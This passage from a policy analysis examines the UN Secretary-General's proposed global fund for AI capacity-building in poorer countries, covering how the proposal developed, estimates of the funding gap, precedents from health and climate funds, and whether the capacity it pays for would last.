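By then Guterres had moved from options towards a fund. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, his speech at the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, he said he would soon consult governments and possible donors about setting up a "Global Fund for AI Capacity Development". *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* records that he asked for $3 billion in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, introducing the appeal with the words "encouraged by the General Assembly of the United Nations".

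The phrase has some basis. In paragraph 63 of the Compact, reproduced in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, governments asked him for voluntary financing options that took the Advisory Body's proposed fund into account. He could reasonably treat that as permission to develop the idea. According to the summary of the United Nations report, he submitted the resulting options "for consideration by the General Assembly", so the choice remains with governments.

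The UN General Assembly did not make that choice in either of the two resolutions that followed. The August 2025 resolution "encourages" work by UN agencies and donations to the panel and the Dialogue. The December resolution encourages "international partnerships" on AI capacity, with more access to open models, training data and computing power. A fund could support such partnerships, but so could a bilateral aid programme or a university exchange.

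Guterres's phrase therefore fairly describes the Assembly's support for AI capacity-building but overstates its position on the fund. The difference might matter to a finance ministry deciding whether to contribute. In these texts, governments requested options but did not decide to create a fund, set a target of $3 billion or ask members to contribute.

### From New Delhi to Barbados

In his New Delhi speech, Guterres named a target but no donors. He did say that governments had "responded to my call" to form a network of AI training and research centres, which the Advisory Body had proposed as the fund's partner. In July he told the Dialogue in Geneva that the network would build on existing initiatives, share knowledge and widen access to training, according to the United Nations.

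The network comes close to what advocates of existing channels want, since the UN only connects centres that governments already run. This can work well when one centre can reuse a course that another has written. It does less for a country with no suitable centre and no money for computing time, unless a richer member pays. The Advisory Body expected the fund to help with such costs, and in Geneva, Guterres asked governments to support both the fund and the network.

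The Dialogue produced general agreement that more investment is needed. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, called "sustained investment" essential, along with cooperation, partnerships and access to technology, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They presented this as an area of "emerging convergence", which is weaker than a negotiated commitment and leaves open whether the investment should come through a fund, a bank or a company. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, more specifically asked the meeting to expand finance for AI infrastructure, "including through the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI" (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026*, 2026).

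Consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues, while most other groups put safety first. This could make fundraising harder, because Guterres wants companies and foundations to help pay for the fund, and some of them may prefer to spend on safety. The two aims overlap, however, because a country needs trained people to test an AI system in its own language. A fund that paid for such testing might appeal to supporters of either aim.

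Guterres told the Dialogue on 6 July that he would "shortly submit" recommendations on the fund to the General Assembly, and Global Issues reported the same promise later that month. On 23 November, at the end of the Barbados summit, the UN's news service wrote in a report carried by allAfrica that he "has proposed" a "Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building". The fund's name had kept changing, and it was still a proposal fourteen months after he announced consultations on establishing it.

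Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs' consultations will feed into the review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Guterres's successor will have to decide whether to press for the fund during that review. By then, governments should have the task force's findings on digital finance.

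## How much money is missing, and would a fund raise it?

To persuade a finance ministry, Guterres's successor will have to show that existing programmes leave a funding gap, that a UN fund would attract money nobody would otherwise give, and that countries would keep the capacity it paid for. The evidence is best for the funding gap.

### Countries without a fund

In his July 2025 United Nations report, Guterres measures the gap mainly by counting countries. Three months earlier, African leaders in Kigali had declared a $60 billion AI fund for their continent. Guterres writes that even if that fund reached all 54 African countries, recently announced programmes might still miss 48 vulnerable states in other regions. Ten of these are least developed countries, and the other 38 are landlocked or small island developing states.

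Guterres counts announcements, so his figure could be too high or too low. A country that no AI fund has promised to help may still have a World Bank loan for its networks, or UN trainers in its ministries. The categories are also broad, and the UN's list of small island developing states includes Singapore, which has little need for a grant to start using AI. But Guterres also assumes the Kigali fund will pay out. If it never does, dozens of African countries belong in the gap as well.

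Divided equally among 48 countries over four years, $1 billion to $3 billion comes to about $5 million to $16 million per country a year, though Guterres doesn't propose an equal division. For comparison, Rwanda and the Gates Foundation announced $7.5 million for a single AI hub working on health, farming and education, according to *Financing the AI Triad*, a University of Oxford white paper (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026). The fund would also serve African countries, which would reduce each share, but shares would be larger at first because it would start with only some of the 48.

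The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI cited "indicative estimates" of $350 million to $1 billion a year, including companies' in-kind contributions. Over four years that would be $1.4 billion to $4 billion, close to Guterres's range. Neither he nor the Advisory Body itemizes what a country's minimum capacity would cost, so the similarity between their figures is limited evidence that the amount is right.

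### Announced, committed, spent

Governments and banks have announced sums for AI in poorer countries that are many times larger than the UN's target, but much less of this money can be shown to exist. Guterres complains that several announcements came "without a clear identification of funding sources". The status of the Kigali fund is also unclear. Guterres writes that the summit "resolved to establish" it, while Velasco and colleagues describe it as a proposal.

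| Initiative | Announced | Evidence of money committed or spent |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund, Kigali, April 2025 | $60 billion | The UN's 2025 report names no contributors |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative, African Development Bank and UN Development Programme (UNDP) | $1 billion a year for ten years | Still inviting funders in October 2026 |
| AI for Development, backed by states and development banks | No total in the UN's report | Already paying for projects |
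| World Bank's Digital Development Partnership | Not an AI pledge | $10.7 billion invested by the end of 2022, in digital projects of many kinds |
| Current AI, backed by governments, foundations and companies | $400 million to start | An initial endowment |
| AI Scaling Hub, Rwanda and the Gates Foundation | $7.5 million | A pledge |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, led by China | No sum | 29 signatory countries in July 2026 |
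| Pax Silica, led by the United States | Three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million | Applications invited in July 2026, for trade security |

In a statement carried by allAfrica's *African Development Bank and UNDP Advance Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026), the African Development Bank speaks of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for the AI 10 Billion Initiative. The bank and UNDP plan to coordinate money held by governments, lenders and investors, and have not promised to pay the whole sum themselves. They will begin in five countries and want to reach 20 by the end of 2027. In each country, they will look for ways to raise productivity with AI, prepare projects for financing, and bring the investors together.

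The bank also disputes that there is a general shortage. It argues that capital for energy, data and skills "already exists" and that a shared focus is missing. If that is right, Guterres's proposed platform for coordinating funders might achieve more than his fund. But a search for projects that investors will finance tends to pass over places that have none, which is where he wants the grants to go.

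Whitehead (2026) reports in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* that in November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the same bank, proposed a $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund that would anchor a wider $50 billion. Adding this to the Kigali figure would give a large total for Africa, but a health ministry in Malawi could not use that total to plan next year's budget.

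World Bank money is more tangible. By the end of 2022, its Digital Development Partnership had invested in broadband, public digital systems and data in more than 80 countries, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. A tier 0 country may need those more urgently than anything labelled AI. That figure doesn't show how much was spent on AI skills or on adapting models, so critics of the fund can't use it to show that the World Bank has already filled the gap.

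The first stage may not have to run on grants. Rwanda financed data centres and shared government platforms largely with cheap loans and technical help, including a World Bank project, and used a joint venture with Korea Telecom for its national data centre. Velasco and colleagues therefore list loans to governments alongside grants as suitable for the earliest stage of building data systems, whereas Guterres relies mainly on grants. But a small Pacific state with unreliable power may lack both the willing lenders and the corporate partner that Rwanda had.

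Companies mostly invest in countries outside the UN's vulnerable categories. For example, Microsoft has announced $1.7 billion for Indonesia and $1.3 billion for Mexico, and Amazon is putting $4 billion into cloud facilities in Chile. By comparison, Google has committed $37 million to AI across all of Africa. This pattern is what we would expect if Guterres is right about low returns.

China's new organisation stresses technology transfer and has attracted mostly low- and middle-income members, according to Mills, but its membership doesn't show how much it spends. Mills also quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as saying that researchers and developers across all 54 African countries have fewer than 1,000 graphics chips available to them. Gill's office promotes the fund, so he has an interest in the number, and it leaves out computing that Africans rent abroad. Still, if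 he is roughly right, the billions announced for the continent have not yet paid for many machines there.

There is probably a shortage of grants for AI skills, data and modest computing in small or very poor states, where investors earn little. This gap is narrower than a general lack of money for AI in poor countries, and nobody has measured its size.

### What UN funds have raised

The Joint SDG Fund, the UN's existing pooled fund for development, is the most discouraging precedent. It received $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. At that rate, it would take 17 years to raise $1 billion and 52 years to raise $3 billion. Companies had given it $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024. Its digital stream, which opened in 2023, had funded one $250,000 project, split between two UN agencies.

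Guterres could fairly reply that technology companies have little reason to contribute to a general development fund, whereas an AI fund would help create their future customers. That may be true, but critics of corporate influence worry about that same commercial interest, and it would be hard to raise large corporate gifts without it.

The Digital Cooperation Fund, which the UN launched in 2023, is closer in subject to the proposed fund but much less ambitious. It paid for the Advisory Body's work. The fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025) reports that donors had committed $8.2 million in total by April 2025. The donors were governments and philanthropic organisations, and none were technology companies. The fund pays for international cooperation and deliberately avoids national projects, so it never sought billions. Even so, donors interested in the UN's digital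 work were making contributions of $2 million at most.

Unitaid has done better with its compulsory charge on airline tickets, which inspired Guterres's proposal for voluntary donations on digital transactions. The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that rate, raising $3 billion would take about 23 years. Digital commerce is much larger than air travel, so the donations could raise more, but a platform could leave a voluntary scheme after one bad quarter.

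It is also hard to tell from totals like these whether the money was additional. Suppose a government gives $50 million to the AI fund and cuts its own digital aid by the same amount. The fund would report a success, but developing countries as a group would have gained nothing. Catching this would require donors to publish how much digital aid they gave before and after contributing, and Guterres's design does not make them do so. Company donations and transaction charges are more likely to be new money because they come from outside aid budgets, but the amounts they would raise are also the least predictable.

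### Why the health funds raised more

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002, or roughly $2.8 billion a year. It spends in a little over a year what Guterres hopes to raise for the entire life of the AI fund. Supporters can take this as proof that governments will give generously to a common fund for a cause they believe in. It is a less clear precedent for a UN fund, because the Global Fund and Gavi, the vaccine alliance, are both independent organisations.

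Both buy things that donors can count, such as tablets and vaccines, and researchers can then estimate how many deaths these prevented. Unitaid's *Reimagining global health* (2025) estimates a return of 46 to 1 on the agency's investments. That number warrants caution because Unitaid commissioned the study, which covers 16 products that countries had already introduced and scaled up "with clear evidence of impact". Leaving out the failures raises the average return. Still, a minister defending an aid budget can point to a treatment, a price and a number of patients. An AI fund has nothing equivalent to offer, and the closest measures so far are strategies adopted and officials trained.

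Vaccine bonds depend instead on public donors' legally binding pledges of up to 20 years. The bonds turn those pledges into money that is available immediately, as Gavi's lawyer Jack Nichols explains in Health Policy Watch's *Innovative finance can strengthen fragile health systems*. According to Guterres, they nearly doubled Gavi's funding in their first five years, though mostly by bringing later payments forward.

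No government has made a binding pledge to the AI fund, and without one the fund has no bonds to sell to investors. The case for spending early is also harder to make. A vaccine protects a child in the year it is given, whereas Guterres concedes that AI bonds would need a much longer horizon than vaccine programmes do. Yet he also proposes that the fund itself might finish its work in two to four years. A donor could reasonably ask why it should commit its budget until the 2040s for a fund that might close around 2030.

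These obstacles aren't all permanent. The fund could begin with uses of AI that have measurable results, such as a tool for reading chest X-rays, and build a record before asking for more money. But such a fund would be smaller and more focused on medicine than the one Guterres describes, and it would do less for national strategies and research centres.

Both sides fear repeating the experience of climate finance. Four of the nine international funds that Velasco and colleagues compared deal with climate or the environment: the Green Climate Fund, the Global Environment Facility, the Adaptation Fund and the Just Transition Transaction. A country seeking help has to learn each fund's rules. Guterres warns that AI funds could likewise duplicate staff, compete for donors and leave behind pilot projects that nobody expands. A pooled fund would reduce these problems only if donors closed or merged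 existing efforts when they joined.

The same comparison led Velasco and colleagues to suggest that no contributor hold more than 20 per cent of a fund's votes. A company that gave a third of the AI fund's money would then have at most a fifth of the votes. This would ease the fear of capture but make very large gifts less attractive. They also recommend raising money in cycles of three to five years and keeping a year's spending in reserve, so that a change of government in one donor country does not stop a project halfway. They present these ideas as hypotheses because nobody has tested them on AI.

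### Would the capacity last?

Velasco and colleagues found no published research that systematically examines which kinds of financing build AI capacity in low-income countries. Governments only began to treat AI as a development priority around 2018, so there has been little time to see what lasts after a grant ends. Confident claims about the fund's long-term effects, for or against, therefore rest on analogy.

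The best available guidance is about what to buy. In its November 2026 brief, the UN's scientific panel says a country can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build its own. The panel judged that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value and currently attract the least investment, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel also found that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing and well-prepared local data.

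This strengthens the case for a modest fund. A few million dollars a year would buy very little frontier computing, but it could pay people to record, transcribe and check speech in a language that commercial developers neglect, and universities and companies could reuse the resulting data many times. The panel's findings give less support to financing large data centres with bonds. The Advisory Body made a similar point in 2024, writing that without talent and data, "compute alone is of no value", and that computing capacity can sit idle or go out of date quickly.

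Institutions are harder to buy. In a United Nations release, Gill summarised the panel's first report, from July 2026, by saying that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". Supporters of the fund read this as a reason to build those institutions, but a sceptic could read it as a prediction that grants will achieve least in the countries the fund puts first. Both readings fit the evidence, and only results from tier 0 countries could show which is right. The UN Innovation Network lists national training programmes, shared computing and locally developed language resources among the panel's practical examples. These show that countries can start such work, but not how often it continues once outside money stops.

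#### The 87 per cent

In the United Nations report, Guterres gives only one success rate for capacity-building. He says 87 per cent of graduates from a course run by the German Agency for International Cooperation went on to implement national AI strategies. In the course's five modules, officials learn to assess algorithms, design controlled trials and write rules for buying AI. Guterres gives no source for the 87 per cent figure and doesn't say how many graduates or countries it covers.

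The 87 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the same report's statement that only about seven of the least developed countries had a strategy in 2024. If the course had trained officials from many of the poorest countries and 87 per cent of them had gone on to implement a strategy, there should be more strategies. Perhaps most graduates came from better-prepared countries, or perhaps "implemented" includes something as small as contributing a chapter. Twenty officials from one ministry could also all count as successes for working on a single document.

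Teaching a procurement officer to question a supplier's accuracy figures still sounds like money well spent, and one could check the course's effect by looking at the contracts the officer signs two years later. Guterres's other examples of help in kind also lack such outcome data. For instance, he describes a group in Nepal that trained health workers in AI-assisted diagnosis and set up telehealth hubs with donated equipment, but doesn't say whether patients got better care or whether the equipment still works.

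A fund could produce some of the missing evidence. Velasco and colleagues suggest paying for roughly the first 12 months, recording the country's starting point, and releasing more money after a review. If the reviewers kept visiting after the last payment, donors would eventually learn which projects lasted. But a fund that closes on schedule would have nobody left to make those visits.

#### Free credits and the bill that follows

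Critics' fear of dependence on suppliers has some support in how countries begin. Most low- and middle-income countries start with donor-supported cloud computing, often from abroad, and call for their own infrastructure as they become more capable, according to T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)* (2025), from a network of think tanks that advises the G20. But they may not get that infrastructure, and the think tanks doubt that countries will make lasting progress without sustained finance.

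Velasco and colleagues point out that cloud services have unpredictable bills and need a good connection, while a national data centre costs more upfront than most countries can pay, is hard to maintain and may be underused. They see regional facilities as a possible compromise and note that not every country needs computing within its borders.

A government's ability to switch providers matters more. When donated credits expire, a ministry that has run an open model and kept copies of its data can switch more easily than one that relies on a single company's private model. The scientific panel's approach of open models and rented computing therefore involves some reliance on suppliers but doesn't tie a country to one of them. Before accepting credits, a fund could insist that ministries be able to use open models and keep copies of their data. It could also ask for a budget line covering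 the first years after the credits run out.

The panel warned in its July report that poorer nations risk being unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they increasingly depend on, according to The Next Web (2026). Credits don't help with this unless a country also has people who can test the systems it uses, and suppliers have little incentive to train customers to find faults.

There is also a case for waiting. Velasco and colleagues warn that large AI investments could draw money away from health, education and basic infrastructure, where returns may be more predictable, and that technology usually gets cheaper. A country that waits three years to buy chips may get far more for its money. They add that investing too little could leave poorer economies permanently behind. The argument for delay applies best to hardware, because engineers who emigrate in the meantime may not come back,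 and nobody can collect this year's harvest records later.
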